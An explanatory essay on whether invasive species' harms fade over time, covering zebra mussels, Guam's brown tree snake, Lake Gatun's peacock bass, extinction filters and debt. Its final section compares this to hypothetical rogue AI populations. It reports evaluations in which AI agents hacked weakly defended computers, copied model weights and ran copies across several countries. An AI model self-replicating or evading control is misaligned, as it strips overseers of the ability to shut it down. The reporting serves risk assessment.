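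The larger native mussels, called unionids, had recovered in some respects. Adults were in better condition, more young appeared, and the young grew faster. But the populations did not rebound. Nobody had collected two of the three formerly common species for several years, and the third seemed close to disappearing.

Strayer and Malcom think the young mussels fail to reach adulthood, probably because predators eat them. The two researchers infer from their statistical models that the earlier changes came mainly from competition for food rather than from zebra mussels attaching to the natives' shells. Food therefore seems to be a smaller problem for unionids than it was in the 1990s, but something else now prevents their return. Zebra mussels could still be harming unionids indirectly if they support more of the predators that eat young unionids.

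Strayer, Fischer and colleagues (2020) found no long-term trend in the number of adult zebra mussels in a 27-year record from the Hudson River (*Long-term variability and density dependence in Hudson River Dreissena populations*). Abundance varied about a hundredfold between years, in cycles of two to five years, so a modest decline would have been hard to detect. The average mussel did become smaller, because mussels grew as fast as before but died younger.

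About half of adult zebra mussels survived each year early in the invasion, according to the Cary Institute, where Strayer worked. Annual survival then fell more than a hundredfold, to fewer than 5 in every 1,000 adults. Blue crabs began eating many more of the mussels, but they account for only part of the extra deaths.

Because small mussels filter less water than large ones, the whole population's filtration fell by 82% over roughly the first two decades. Whether the per-capita effect (E) also fell depends on whether it is measured per mussel or per gram. If the number of mussels stayed level, the average mussel was filtering 82% less water, so E per individual fell by the same percentage. But the same number of smaller mussels weighs less, so when measured by biomass, at least part of the change is a fall in A, and each gram of mussel may have been filtering as much as before.

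In the Hudson, therefore, the zebra mussels' impact declined while they stayed numerous, but this is not evidence that native competitors adapted to them. The fingernail clams may have returned simply because smaller zebra mussels left them more to eat. This also makes the recovery easier to reverse. If fewer adult zebra mussels died each year, the mussels would live longer, grow larger and could again remove most of the river's plankton. Strayer cautioned that the recovery might not last, and that even if it did, about twenty years of ecological and economic damage would be too much to dismiss.

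### African grass and nitrogen in Hawaii

An ecosystem process can return to its earlier rate while native species remain absent. In the early 1990s, Carla D'Antonio studied sites in Hawaii Volcanoes National Park that African molasses grass and other non-native grasses had invaded. About two decades later, she and Stephanie Yelenik returned to the marked sites, where nobody had managed the grass since. *Impacts of plant invasions become less robust over time* (Cohen 2013) describes what they found.

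In the 1990s, the grasses sped up nitrogen mineralization, the process that converts nitrogen in dead plant matter into forms plants can absorb. This helped the grasses grow. Seventeen years later, the rate had fallen by half, to its level before the invasion. Rainfall can also affect the rate, and Yelenik and D'Antonio measured it only in two short periods. They found that rainfall had been similar in both, and a laboratory test at constant moisture gave much the same result.

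The grasses were also dying back and covered less ground, so nitrogen cycling may have fallen because there was less grass, because the remaining grass had a weaker effect, or both. From the soil results alone, the ecosystem would seem to have recovered. Thakur and colleagues found a similar pattern across many invasions, with effects on soil weakening while losses of plant diversity deepened.

Yelenik and D'Antonio planted seedlings of seven native and non-native species to find out whether woody plants could now return. They added nitrogen to some plots to imitate the early invasion and reduced competition from the grass in others to imitate the later one. Five of the seven species grew and survived better with either treatment. As the invasion aged, the thinner grass competed less with these plants, but the soil supplied less nitrogen, so their prospects had not clearly improved.

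The other two species, the native koa tree and the non-native *Morella faya* from the Canary Islands, did much better under the later conditions. Both are nitrogen fixers. Bacteria in their roots supply them with nitrogen from the air, so they depend less on soil nitrogen. *Morella* grows faster than koa, birds spread its seeds, and it was already moving into the sites quickly. Koa was sparse in the region, spread slowly, and was not arriving on its own.

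Another invader, the tree *Morella*, was therefore likely to replace the grass. *Morella* might provide some of what a native tree does, such as shade, and restore the sites' woody biomass. But because it adds nitrogen to the soil, it could also undo the recovery in nitrogen cycling. Cohen reports that the researchers saw the grass dieback as a chance to plant native species before other invaders filled the gaps.

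## When impact seems to fade because vulnerable species are gone

An invader's measured impact can fall to zero even if no native species has become better at coping with it. If the most vulnerable natives die out early, later studies can include only the survivors, which may never have suffered much. On Guam, the brown tree snake eliminated most of the forest birds within decades, and the few species that remain nest or roost where snakes are scarce. In Lake Gatun in Panama, native fish near the shore were still 96% less abundant 45 years after a predatory fish arrived, yet a comparison with an uninvaded lake found no significant difference in native diversity. Other errors can also make harm seem to fade, and some losses may not have happened yet.

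### The extinction filter

Suppose a grassland has 20 native plant species when an invader arrives, and 8 of them vanish in the first decade. In year 50, ecologists compare the remaining 12 in plots with and without the invader and find that they grow equally well in both. The ecologists measure no impact, even though the grassland has lost 8 species.

An extinction filter is the early loss of vulnerable species, which leaves a community of resistant survivors. In *Extinction filters and current resilience*, Balmford (1996) argued that past events help explain why species differ so much in their vulnerability to present threats. Communities appear far more resilient to a threat if they have faced a similar one before. Balmford saw this as a reason to look harder at the places most at risk rather than as reassurance about invaded ones.

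A filter can also look like a gradual recovery. Suppose that in year 5 the 8 vulnerable species have fallen to half their normal numbers and the other 12 are unharmed. The average loss per species is (8 × 50% + 12 × 0%) / 20, or 20%. By year 50 the 8 vulnerable species are gone, and the average loss among the 12 still present is 0%. A meta-analysis that included both results would show a declining impact, although no species had changed its response to the invader.

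Whether ecologists notice the loss depends on what they compare.

| Comparison in year 50 | Native species counted | Apparent loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors with and without the invader, at the same site | 12 and 12 | None | Leaves out the species that vanished |
| The invaded site and an uninvaded one | 12 and 20 | 8 species | The sites may have differed before the invasion |
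| The site now and in records from before the invasion | 12 and 20 | 8 species | Other conditions may have changed since |

Even the last two comparisons fail if ecologists count all species together. In *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, Downey and Richardson (2016) warn that a single count of species cannot demonstrate extinction and that non-native arrivals often raise the total.

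Invasions remove some kinds of plant sooner than others. Downey and Richardson cite a study from New Zealand in which 24% of native plant species disappeared during 26 years of invasion by the vine *Clematis vitalba*. The loss was 37% for herbaceous plants and 9% for vines, and no tall tree species disappeared. In South Africa, the oldest stands of the Australian wattle *Acacia saligna* had none of the protea-family shrubs that store their seeds in cones, while bracken persisted. An ecologist who studied only bracken in those stands would probably conclude that the wattle did little harm.

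### Guam's surviving birds

The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam after the Second World War. In *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake*, Wiles, Bart and colleagues (2003) found from surveys between 1976 and 1998 that the snake had severely affected 22 of the island's 25 resident bird species, including 17 of the 18 native ones. Twelve species had probably stopped breeding on the main island. Declines of 90% or more took an average of 8.9 years along three roadside routes and 1.6 years in a 100-hectare patch of forest.

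Birds were most likely to persist if they could nest and roost where snakes were uncommon. Larger birds also lasted longer, but their size seems only to have delayed their disappearance. Someone surveying the birds in the middle of the decline could have mistaken the larger species for resistant ones.

Most of the birds that a snake could kill are gone, so each snake now probably kills far fewer native birds than a snake did in the 1970s. The per-capita effect, E, has fallen steeply if it means native birds killed per snake, but there is little sign of a fall if it means the danger that a snake poses to a bird within reach. Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, reported that snakes preyed heavily on birds used as trap bait in areas where wild birds had declined, and rarely or never in areas where bird populations were stable. The snakes were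 therefore still a threat to birds in places where few wild ones remained.

Savidge's traps date from the years of the collapse, but more recent evidence comes from the Såli, or Micronesian starling, one of the last native birds on the island. *Recent recovery and expansion of Guam's locally endangered Såli (Micronesian Starling)* (Pollock, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) cites tracking studies in which about 26% of young starlings survived after leaving the nest. Snakes caused 56% of the deaths, so they killed about four in every ten fledglings. These birds lived around an air force base where trappers remove thousands of snakes a year. Young birds made up 8.9% of the starlings there in 2018, compared with 51.4% of those counted on Guam in the late 1970s.

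The starling survives mainly because it can live in towns. It nests in buildings and lamp posts, and snakes tend to avoid roads, bright lights and open lawns. Tracked birds fed in the forest by day but nearly always returned to the developed part of the base to roost. They may have learned to do this, but the high death rate among fledglings suggests that any such learning gives them little protection.

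Snake-free Saipan can be used as an uninvaded comparison for Guam. It has similar growing seasons and plants, and until recently it had similar birds. All About Birds' *The Snake that Ate Guam's Birds* describes a study in which birds made 95% of the visits to two bird-pollinated tree species on Saipan. Guam's introduced animals give the snakes plenty to eat, but they are less effective than native birds in roles such as pollination. A study of only the surviving starlings would also miss this loss of pollination.

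### Peacock bass in Lake Gatun

The peacock bass, a large predator from the Amazon basin, escaped from a fishing pond in Panama in the late 1960s and soon colonised Lake Gatun, a reservoir that forms part of the Panama Canal. The ecologists Thomas Zaret and Robert Paine documented that the native fish collapsed immediately. Sharpe, De León and colleagues repeated the original sampling methods at two sites for *Tropical fish community does not recover 45 years after predator introduction* (2017).

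Peacock bass were still the most abundant predator. Native fish near the shore were 96% less abundant than before the introduction, and rarefied species richness had fallen by 64%. This measure estimates the number of species in a sample of a fixed size, so that catches of different sizes can be compared. In one arm of the lake, Zaret and Paine had recorded 12 native species in 1972, before the bass arrived there. Sharpe's team caught only three of them, according to the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute's *Predator invasion had devastating, long-term effects on native fish*.

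The team also compared two lakes that have peacock bass with Lake Bayano, which has none. Native fish were 5 to 40 times less abundant in the invaded lakes. Small native fish, the bass's usual prey, were 307 times less abundant in Gatun than in Bayano. But total native diversity did not differ significantly between the lakes. The team took this to mean that many species had become scarce but few had disappeared.

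The two diversity results are compatible if species that vanished from the historical sampling sites survive elsewhere in the lake. The comparison also depends heavily on how diverse Bayano happened to be, because it was the only uninvaded lake. Someone who had only the species totals for the three lakes might conclude that peacock bass do no lasting harm.

An extinction filter explains only part of what happened in Gatun. The remaining native species are still scarce, but they should be about as abundant as before if the bass had only removed vulnerable species and left resistant ones. Other non-native fish, including Nile tilapia and the jaguar cichlid, have increased in the lake and may have slowed any recovery. They are unlikely to have caused the original collapse, which followed soon after the bass arrived. Gatun may also be an unusually bad place for small fish, because reservoirs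 lack many of the refuges found in natural waters.

### Could a filter explain the trout result?

In *The negative ecological impacts of a globally introduced species decrease with time*, Závorka and colleagues suggested local extinction of vulnerable native species as one possible cause of the decline in harm from brown trout. Researchers who arrive a century after the trout can measure harm only to the native species that are left. Experiments have the same problem if they use native animals from streams that trout have long occupied.

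If trout have already eliminated the vulnerable species, the measured harm to individuals and populations should fall, because the remaining species are hardier. Streams with trout should still have fewer species than streams without them, because the lost species are still missing. The decline in the trout data was consistent across levels of biological organisation, so the loss of vulnerable species is probably not the whole explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because a difference between levels could be hard to detect, and a community study without a good trout-free comparison would also overlook the lost species. Separating the experiments by where the natives came from would be more informative. If natives from trout-free streams suffer as much from long-established trout as from recent arrivals, the trout themselves have not become less harmful.

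### Sites that differed from the start

Chronosequences can mislead in either direction if the older and newer sites differed to begin with.

Suppose an invader removes 4 native species from every site within a few years and then does no further harm. It first reached river meadows with 24 native species and later spread to hillsides with 20. A survey today would find 20 native species in the meadows and 16 on the hillsides, so the meadows would seem to have recovered with time, even though they have regained no species. If the invader had instead started on roadsides with 16 native species, the survey would find 12 there, and the loss would seem to deepen with time.

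Pairing each invaded site with an uninvaded neighbour solves the problem only if the two were alike before the invasion, and uninvaded sites often differ in ways that kept invaders out. Gilbert and Levine (2013), in *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, note that native plants in invaded ecosystems often live in patchy, marginal habitats that do not suit their non-native competitors. An uninvaded patch of thin soil may always have had fewer species than the meadow beside it, in which case the comparison would understate how many species the meadow has lost.

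Following a single site avoids these differences, but other changes there can affect the results. Researchers surveyed Lake Gatun's fish in 2013–2016 and again in 2019–2023 to study the effect of the canal's expansion, according to NC Sea Grant (2026). Anyone who repeats the peacock bass survey now will have to separate the effects of the bass from those of the wider canal.

### Short studies, long studies and late baselines

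In *Temporal biases in studying invasive species' impacts*, Ornelas and Lockwood (2017) compiled nearly 2,000 studies of impact and reported that most measurements cover less than a year. Short studies focused on populations, while long ones examined whole communities more often than expected.

An ecologist can spend one summer at a site invaded a century ago, so a short study doesn't always mean a recent invasion. But if longer studies tend to cover later stages of invasion, a meta-analysis may compare early harm to populations with late harm to communities. A one-year study might find that an invader has halved the population of one native plant, while a thirty-year study might find that the site has lost 10% of its species. The second figure is smaller, but the plant in the first study may be among the species lost rather than recovered.

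Ecologists who start work decades after an invader arrives may also treat the community they find as normal, which is called a shifting baseline. Guam's starlings, for example, recovered from roughly 100 birds in the early 1990s to nearly 1,500 in 2018, but that was still about 91% below the 16,776 birds that surveyors estimated in 1981. Even 1981 is a late baseline, because by then the starling had disappeared from nearly all of southern and central Guam. In a survey published in 1947, it made up almost 60% of the birds counted.

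Pollock and colleagues attribute the increase since the 1990s to snake control and the safety of urban areas, so it is not evidence that the snake's impact fades by itself.

Old records can correct a baseline measured too late. A few months before he died, Paine sent Sharpe a large stack of unpublished data from the original Gatun study. Without that study, her team could still have compared lakes but could not have measured the 96% decline.

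### Losses still to come

A study can also underestimate harm if it is done too early, because some species that are still present may be part of an extinction debt, meaning they will die out if conditions stay as they are. Gilbert and Levine (2010), in *Transforming Landscapes*, describe how this debt arises when a species living in scattered patches colonises new ones too slowly to make up for those where it dies out.

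A simple model shows how long the process can take. Let p be the share of all patches that a native plant occupies, and h the share that the invader has not taken. The plant dies out in occupied patches at a yearly rate e, and c measures how readily it colonises empty ones:

change in p per year = c × p × (h − p) − e × p

The plant can persist only if c × h is greater than e. Suppose there are 100 patches, c is 0.05 and e is 0.02. Before the invasion h is 1, and the plant settles at 60 patches. The invader then takes 70 patches at random, leaving the plant in 18. Now c × h is 0.015, so the plant is bound to disappear, but slowly. It still occupies about 10 patches after 50 years, 6 after a century and 2 after three centuries. A survey in year 50 would list the plant as present, and it might be growing well in each patch it occupies.

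The model probably underestimates the harm to native plants, because it leaves the colonisation rate (c) and extinction rate (e) unchanged after the invasion. The University of Toronto, where Gilbert worked, explains that small, isolated patches of native plants produce fewer seeds, die out more often and are harder to recolonise. The final extinction may come hundreds of years after the invasion, according to the university's *Invading species can extinguish native plants*. Gilbert suggests connecting the existing patches by creating new ones where conditions are too poor for the invaders.

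Extinction debt may help explain why invasive plants have driven so few native plants extinct, a fact long used to argue against worrying about them. Gilbert and Levine conclude that invasions in many parts of the world are too recent to reveal their full effect on native biodiversity. Downey and Richardson accept that no native plant extinction can be attributed entirely or directly to an invasive plant, but they find abundant evidence of the steps that lead to extinction, such as shrinking populations and local losses. Some species also survive as dormant seeds, for more than 400 years in extreme cases, so a plant missing from a survey may not be extinct.

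Much of the evidence for extinction debt comes from habitat loss rather than invasion. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* reports that, in 147 fragments of European grassland, the number of long-lived specialist plant species matched the past landscape better than the present one. This suggests that habitat loss had not yet caused all the plant extinctions it eventually would. Short-lived butterflies showed no debt after about 40 years. Lifespan could also explain why *Clematis* eliminated herbaceous plants but no tall trees in New Zealand. The trees may be resistant, or they may live longer than 26 years.

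Population size also affects how quickly extinctions follow habitat loss. Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, estimated how long half of an extinction debt takes to become actual extinctions. For mammals, birds, reptiles and plants, this half-life rose with roughly the square root of the average number of individuals per species before the habitat loss. Four times as many individuals therefore meant a half-life about twice as long. In the model communities of *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities*, many species disappeared quickly and others followed over much longer periods, so a slowdown in extinctions does not mean that they have stopped.

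An extinction debt is a forecast, and some of the species expected to die out may survive if pathogens weaken the invader or the natives adapt within those centuries.

### How to tell adaptation from filtering

Filtering and adaptation imply different histories for the species that remain. If only filtering occurred, the 12 survivors in the grassland were as resistant in year 1 as in year 50. If they adapted, the invader harms them less now than it did at first. The best evidence therefore comes from measuring each species' response early in the invasion and again decades later. Both processes can occur in one community, where evolutionary rescue saves some species while others die out.

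Removing the invader would not show which explanation is right, because natives might do no better without it whether they were always resistant or have adapted. If nobody measured the early response, ecologists can instead compare natives of the same species from invaded and uninvaded places. Sharpe, de Lira and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the prey naiveté hypothesis*, did this with *Astyanax ruberrimus*, a small fish once among the most common in Lake Gatun's watershed. They put groups of three fish in tanks and added water that had held a peacock bass.

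Fish from a stream without bass did not react. Fish from a river that bass had occupied for 49 years, or about 25 generations, briefly left their shelter and then swam closer together, a common defence in small fish. The loss of whole species cannot explain this difference within one species, so the fish may have learned or evolved to recognise the bass. The experiment could not separate learning from evolution.

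The evidence for either is tentative. The team tested only one population of each kind, and the two may have differed before the bass arrived. Fish from the uninvaded stream also ignored the scent of their native predator, so they may be less cautious in general. The responses were small, and the researchers did not correct for running 16 separate tests, which raises the risk of a chance result.

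Even if the fish have learned to recognise the bass, they remain more than 20 times less abundant where it lives. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that the fish's defences may be wrong for the bass, or that it is too fast for them. The experiment is therefore possible evidence that the fish have adapted, but not that their population is recovering.

Reintroducing a lost species would test for the filter more directly. If individuals with no experience of the invader die as quickly as their predecessors did, the invader is still as dangerous, and its impact seemed to fade only because the vulnerable species had gone. If they survive, the invader or its surroundings must have changed. On Guam, snakes would probably kill the reintroduced birds. Pollock and colleagues report a general presumption that native forest species cannot recover across the island without effective snake control.

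## What naturalization means and what it does not show

People often call a long-established non-native species "naturalized", a word with at least three meanings. It can mean that the species maintains its population without human help, that native species have adjusted to it, or that people have come to accept it. Each can be true without the others, and none implies that the species does little harm, though the word can suggest it. The brown tree snake, for example, maintained its numbers on Guam without human help while it eliminated most of the forest birds.

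### A population that sustains itself

In *Naturalization and invasion of alien plants* (2000), Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues checked how 157 papers, mostly about woody plants, used the word "naturalized". In 29% it meant "invasive", and in 25% it meant simply "non-native". Another 23% used it in its conventional sense, for plants that reproduce and keep up their numbers without direct human intervention. A further 8% limited that sense to plants that do so in natural or semi-natural vegetation. The remaining 15% gave too little detail to tell.

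The team recommended the conventional sense, in which a naturalized plant has to survive local conditions, reproduce regularly and sustain its population over many life cycles. A garden plant that seeds itself occasionally but would disappear if people stopped introducing it is only a "casual". A naturalized plant becomes invasive when its offspring grow up and reproduce far from the parents. For plants that spread by seed, the team suggested a distance of more than 100 metres in less than 50 years. Many of the eucalyptus species planted in Africa and the Americas are naturalized but do not spread that far.

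None of these criteria measures harm. Richardson and colleagues estimated that 50 to 80% of invasive plants are pests or weeds, and that perhaps 10% transform ecosystems over large areas. Cheatgrass, melaleuca and Hawaii's molasses grass are naturalized plants in this last group. Other invasive plants are also naturalized but have no detectable effect. A self-sustaining population does make lasting harm more likely, because the species will not die out when people stop introducing it.

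Persistence for a set number of years is also weak evidence that a species' impact has declined. The reference work *Flora Europaea* counts a plant as "effectively naturalized" once it has been established at a single site for at least 25 years. Giant hogweed could have met that standard in Czech grasslands before the native plants there recovered, which took about 30 years.

### Native species that recognise the newcomer

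In *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* (2012), Carthey and Banks argued that an introduced species becomes native when the native species it threatens are no longer naive and respond to it effectively. Their test case was the dingo, which people brought to Australia about 4,000 years ago. Some parts of the country protect it as a native animal, and others persecute it as an introduced pest.

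They tested the idea with pet dogs and cats. Dogs are so closely related to dingoes that the two interbreed, whereas cats have been in Australia for only about 200 years. If thousands of years with dingoes had taught bandicoots to fear dogs, bandicoots should avoid gardens with dogs but not those with cats.

Carthey and Banks delivered 2,000 questionnaires to homes beside national parks in Sydney, where bandicoots come out at night and dig cone-shaped holes in lawns. They received 227 replies and kept the 197 from homes with unpaved gardens that bandicoots could enter. Of these gardens, 97 had no pets, 52 had dogs and 36 had cats. The researchers excluded the other 12, which had both, from the comparison. Gardens with dogs were less likely to have any holes, and fresh holes appeared there less often and in smaller numbers. Gardens with cats did not differ from those without pets. Most owners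 kept their dogs indoors at night, so the dogs were probably not just chasing the bandicoots away.

The result for cats is hard to interpret. As the researchers point out, cats roam beyond their own gardens, so a garden without a cat may be no safer than one with a cat. Bandicoots could therefore be wary of cats and still show no preference for gardens without them. The evidence on dogs is mixed, because residents with dogs saw the bandicoots themselves about as often as residents without pets did. Carthey and Banks called their results preliminary.

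Tasmania offered a further test, because dingoes never reached it. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* surveyed 548 residents in and around Hobart and found that bandicoots avoided neither dogs nor cats. This fits the dingo explanation, but the Hobart survey asked about sightings and droppings, not holes, because residents might have confused bandicoot holes with those of other animals such as echidnas. Sightings had not differed in Sydney either, so bandicoots in the two cities may behave alike. The surveys also mostly concerned different bandicoot species, which further weakens the comparison.

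Even if mainland bandicoots recognise dogs, that would not show that dingoes have done little harm. Biologists think dingoes were at least partly responsible for the disappearance of the thylacine, the Tasmanian devil and the Tasmanian native hen from the mainland. A prey species that has died out no longer counts as naive, so an invader could meet the criterion partly through the extinction filter, by eliminating the species that failed to adapt.

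Surviving prey may also recognise an invader and still suffer from it, as seems true of yellow-spotted monitors and cane toads. Two of the Sydney residents reported that their dog had killed a bandicoot in the previous six months. One prey species' response is weak evidence of how others will respond, so an invader could count as native for one and alien for another.

*Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* suggests comparing an introduced predator's impact with that of native predators. In earlier predator-removal experiments, the effect on prey was typically 0.400 to 0.910 for native predators and 1.224 to 3.046 for non-native ones. Ship rats had an effect of 0.92 on a small Australian reptile, close to the top of the native range. This comparison measures harm more directly than testing whether prey recognize the predator, but one reptile's result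 does not show how rats affect birds. The comparison also makes low harm part of the definition of "native", just as some definitions of "invasive" include harm.

### Plants that arrived before 1492

Botanists in Central Europe often divide introduced plants by date of arrival. Archaeophytes arrived before 1492, the year Columbus reached the Americas, and neophytes arrived later. An archaeophyte has therefore been in the region for more than five centuries, but the label doesn't indicate how much harm the plant did on arrival or does now.

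The boundary is also a poor measure of how long native species have had to adjust. It separates a plant that arrived in 1480 from one that arrived in 1500, but puts the second in the same group as a plant that arrived in 2020.

If archaeophytes turned out to do less harm on average than neophytes, time might not be the reason. Many of the oldest introductions are farmland weeds, which may do little harm in woods or meadows because they seldom grow there. Nobody surveyed the native vegetation before archaeophytes arrived, so early losses would be hard to detect. Archaeophytes that died out long ago may also be missing from the record, which would leave only those that suited the region.

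Australian federal law uses a similar cut-off and treats species that arrived before 1400, including the dingo, as native. Carthey and Banks reject such dates as arbitrary. A date is easier to apply than a test of naivety, but it does not measure a species' impact.

### Acceptance by people

Haubrock and colleagues cite the little owl as an introduced species that people in Britain once feared and now cherish. The owl may have become less harmful, the early fears may have been exaggerated, or people may have grown used to it. To tell these explanations apart, ecologists would need records from both periods of the owl's numbers and its effect on prey.

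Opinion can also turn against a species. Americans first welcomed tamarisk, a shrub from Eurasia and Africa, as a garden ornamental and later as a shade tree for desert farms. When water ran short in the Southwest in the 1930s, people began to call tamarisks "water thieves". Davis et al. (2011), a group of 19 ecologists, cite later research that found tamarisks use water at about the same rate as comparable native plants. The southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird, now prefers to nest in them. Tamarisk has therefore become part of the ecosystem without gaining public acceptance. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Congress authorised $80 million to control and eradicate it.

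People may also value a species that does severe damage. Two species of spinefoot, a plant-eating fish, have turned algal forests on Mediterranean reefs into bare rock, yet they rank first in Cyprus's fisheries by both volume and value. Acceptance does not require a self-sustaining population either, since people value wheat, which depends on farmers to sow it.

Haubrock and colleagues warn that once people accept a species introduced long ago, they may disregard scientific evidence of its long-term harm, or even try to conserve it. They do not estimate how often this happens. They also note that public perceptions influence what data researchers collect, where, and for how long. If people stop monitoring a species because they have come to like it, its harm could continue unrecorded and seem to have faded.

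### Judging species by their effects or their origin

In 2011, researchers disagreed in *Nature* about how much a species' origin should matter. Davis et al. argued that conservationists should set priorities by whether a species benefits or harms biodiversity, human health, ecosystem services and the economy, rather than by where it came from.

The case made in "Don't judge species on their origins" is strongest where managers have spent heavily on a species without good evidence of harm. For 20 years, park staff and hundreds of volunteers dug up devil's claw, a Mexican plant, by hand along 60 kilometres of creek bed in an Australian national park. There was little evidence that it reduced biodiversity or altered nutrient cycling, and it still grows there. The US Department of Agriculture once planted non-native honeysuckles to improve bird habitat, and later banned the sale of several species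 in more than 25 states. Yet areas of Pennsylvania with more of these honeysuckles had more native bird species. The insect suspected of killing the most trees in North America was the native mountain pine beetle.

Davis and his colleagues accepted that some introduced species are harmful. They cited avian malaria, probably introduced in the early 1900s, which had killed off more than half of Hawaii's native bird species, and they supported efforts to control seriously harmful invaders. Their weakest argument is that introductions have almost always increased the number of species in a region. The Lake Gatun and Texas ant studies show that severe declines in particular native species can occur without showing up in the total.

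Simberloff (2011) and 140 co-signatories replied in *Non-natives* that Davis and his colleagues had attacked two straw men. Most ecologists, he wrote, oppose only introduced species that threaten ecosystems, habitats or other species, and they do not ignore the benefits of the rest. Richardson, Pyšek and Rejmánek signed the letter, and eleven years earlier they had proposed that "invasive" should imply nothing about harm. Their earlier paper supports Simberloff's description of what biologists believe, but it does not address the example of devil's claw, which concerns what managers did.

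Simberloff's best argument is that an introduced species may do little visible harm for decades and then become a serious problem, as the Brazilian pepper shrub did in Florida. He took this example from J. J. Ewel, one of Davis's co-authors. Someone who judges a new arrival only by its measured effects may therefore call it harmless too early. Lerdau and Wickham, in a letter printed with Simberloff's, pointed out that studies of impact can take years, whereas control is often easier and cheaper soon after detection.

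Lerdau and Wickham also gave an example of why origin may help predict harm. The red turpentine beetle attacks only weakened trees in its native North America but kills healthy ones in China. They attributed the difference partly to a lack of predators and pathogens like those it faces at home, and partly to its attraction to Chinese pines closely related to its usual hosts.

The two sides also cited different figures on eradication in the Galápagos. Davis and his colleagues reported that only 4 of 30 planned plant eradications since 1996 had succeeded, while Simberloff reported that 27 invasive species had been eradicated. Both could be right, because the first figure covers plant projects and the second invasive species in general.

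Both sides accept that a harmless introduced species can become harmful. Davis et al. add that the same is true of native species, especially where conditions are changing quickly. To settle whether the risk is equal, ecologists would need to follow native and non-native species that currently do no detectable harm, in similar habitats and at similar abundance, and record how many later cause damage.

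The probability of later harm also affects whether early eradication is worthwhile. Suppose that eradicating a new plant costs $1 million and always works, and that the plant would cause $50 million of damage if it turned harmful. Ignoring any benefits from the plant, eradication is worthwhile if the chance of its turning harmful is above 2%. If long-term records showed a 10% chance, Simberloff's caution would be justified even for plants that look harmless, whereas at 0.5% routine eradication would waste money.

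Existing evidence favours Simberloff's view for the early decades. In European rivers, harm appeared only after the first five years, and eastern US forest plots lost native tree species after non-native arrivals but not after native ones. Neither study followed native and non-native species matched in advance, and neither covers centuries. In pot experiments, plants from older invasions competed less strongly. If this also happens in the field, a plant's origin may become less useful for predicting its effects the longer the plant has been present.

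Records of impact cannot show how much each effect should count. Two people could agree on how much water tamarisks use, how many flycatchers nest in them and how many native trees would replace them, and still disagree about whether to cut them down.

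## Would the harms of a lasting AI population fade in the same way?

AI systems that kept copying themselves from computer to computer, outside anyone's control, would resemble an invasive species in that they would spread without human help and affect institutions with little experience of them. Their harm might fade as those institutions adjusted. But while the systems kept multiplying, total harm would fall only if the harm done by each one shrank faster than their number grew. Such a population is still hypothetical. In tests, AI agents have broken into weakly defended computers and launched working copies of themselves there, but it is unclear whether those copies could last long against real defences.

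### What a persistent AI population would need

A persistent AI population is a group of AI systems that keep running and copying themselves outside anyone's effective control. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, discussed this possibility in 2024 as "rogue replication". A program that escapes but stops running a week later does not count. Neither does a chatbot with millions of users, because its developer can switch it off.

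*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, breaks replication down into four capabilities. An AI system must obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install them on new computers, acquire the money or computing power to run more copies, and keep its access to those computers for long periods while evading human control. If the developer has published the weights, as with "open-weight" models, obtaining them is no obstacle.

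A population with all four capabilities would be naturalized in the botanists' sense, but it might not be very harmful. AISI says the consequences could range from a nuisance like spam to costly cyberattacks, and warns that they may be especially hard to reverse.

Total harm would depend on the number of AI systems and the harm each one does, much as an invader's impact depends on its range, abundance and per-capita effect. As with invasive species, the question is whether the harm per system could fall far enough for total harm to shrink while the systems remained.

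### How close current systems are

On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks in RepliBench's first results, the best of seven models had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models were good at renting computing power and handling cryptocurrency, but they never passed a bank-style identity check and struggled to keep copies running.

Scores have since risen quickly. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. AISI still thought real-world replication was unlikely to succeed, because a system would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. It had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

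A chain of steps is hard to complete, but this obstacle can disappear quickly as each step becomes more reliable. A system with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps completes all four only 13% of the time. If the chance per step rises to 90%, that figure rises to 66%.

The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a test by Palisade Research, a security lab, in which an AI agent broke into a remote computer, copied a model's weights there and started a working copy, which then attacked other computers. The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that this increase was for Anthropic's models, while the rate for OpenAI's rose from 0% to 33%.

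These figures overstate how close the models are to replicating on their own. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cannot reach their own weights, so in the tests they installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. The target computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. But agents running on Qwen did copy their own weights. In one run they left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, so anyone trying to shut them all down would have to deal with four legal systems.

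On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on cheap, often poorly secured internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in their weights) could carry out many of the steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026). The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic predicted that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

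Outside experts quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) disagreed about how much this matters. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worried about self-copying software that could improvise ways into new devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was reasonable to consider after recent revelations about rogue AI activity, but cautioned against treating it as a prediction. The tests removed real obstacles and success rates have risen quickly in every series, so Martin's criticism is a better reason to doubt that the danger is immediate than to dismiss it altogether.

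### The argument for fading harm

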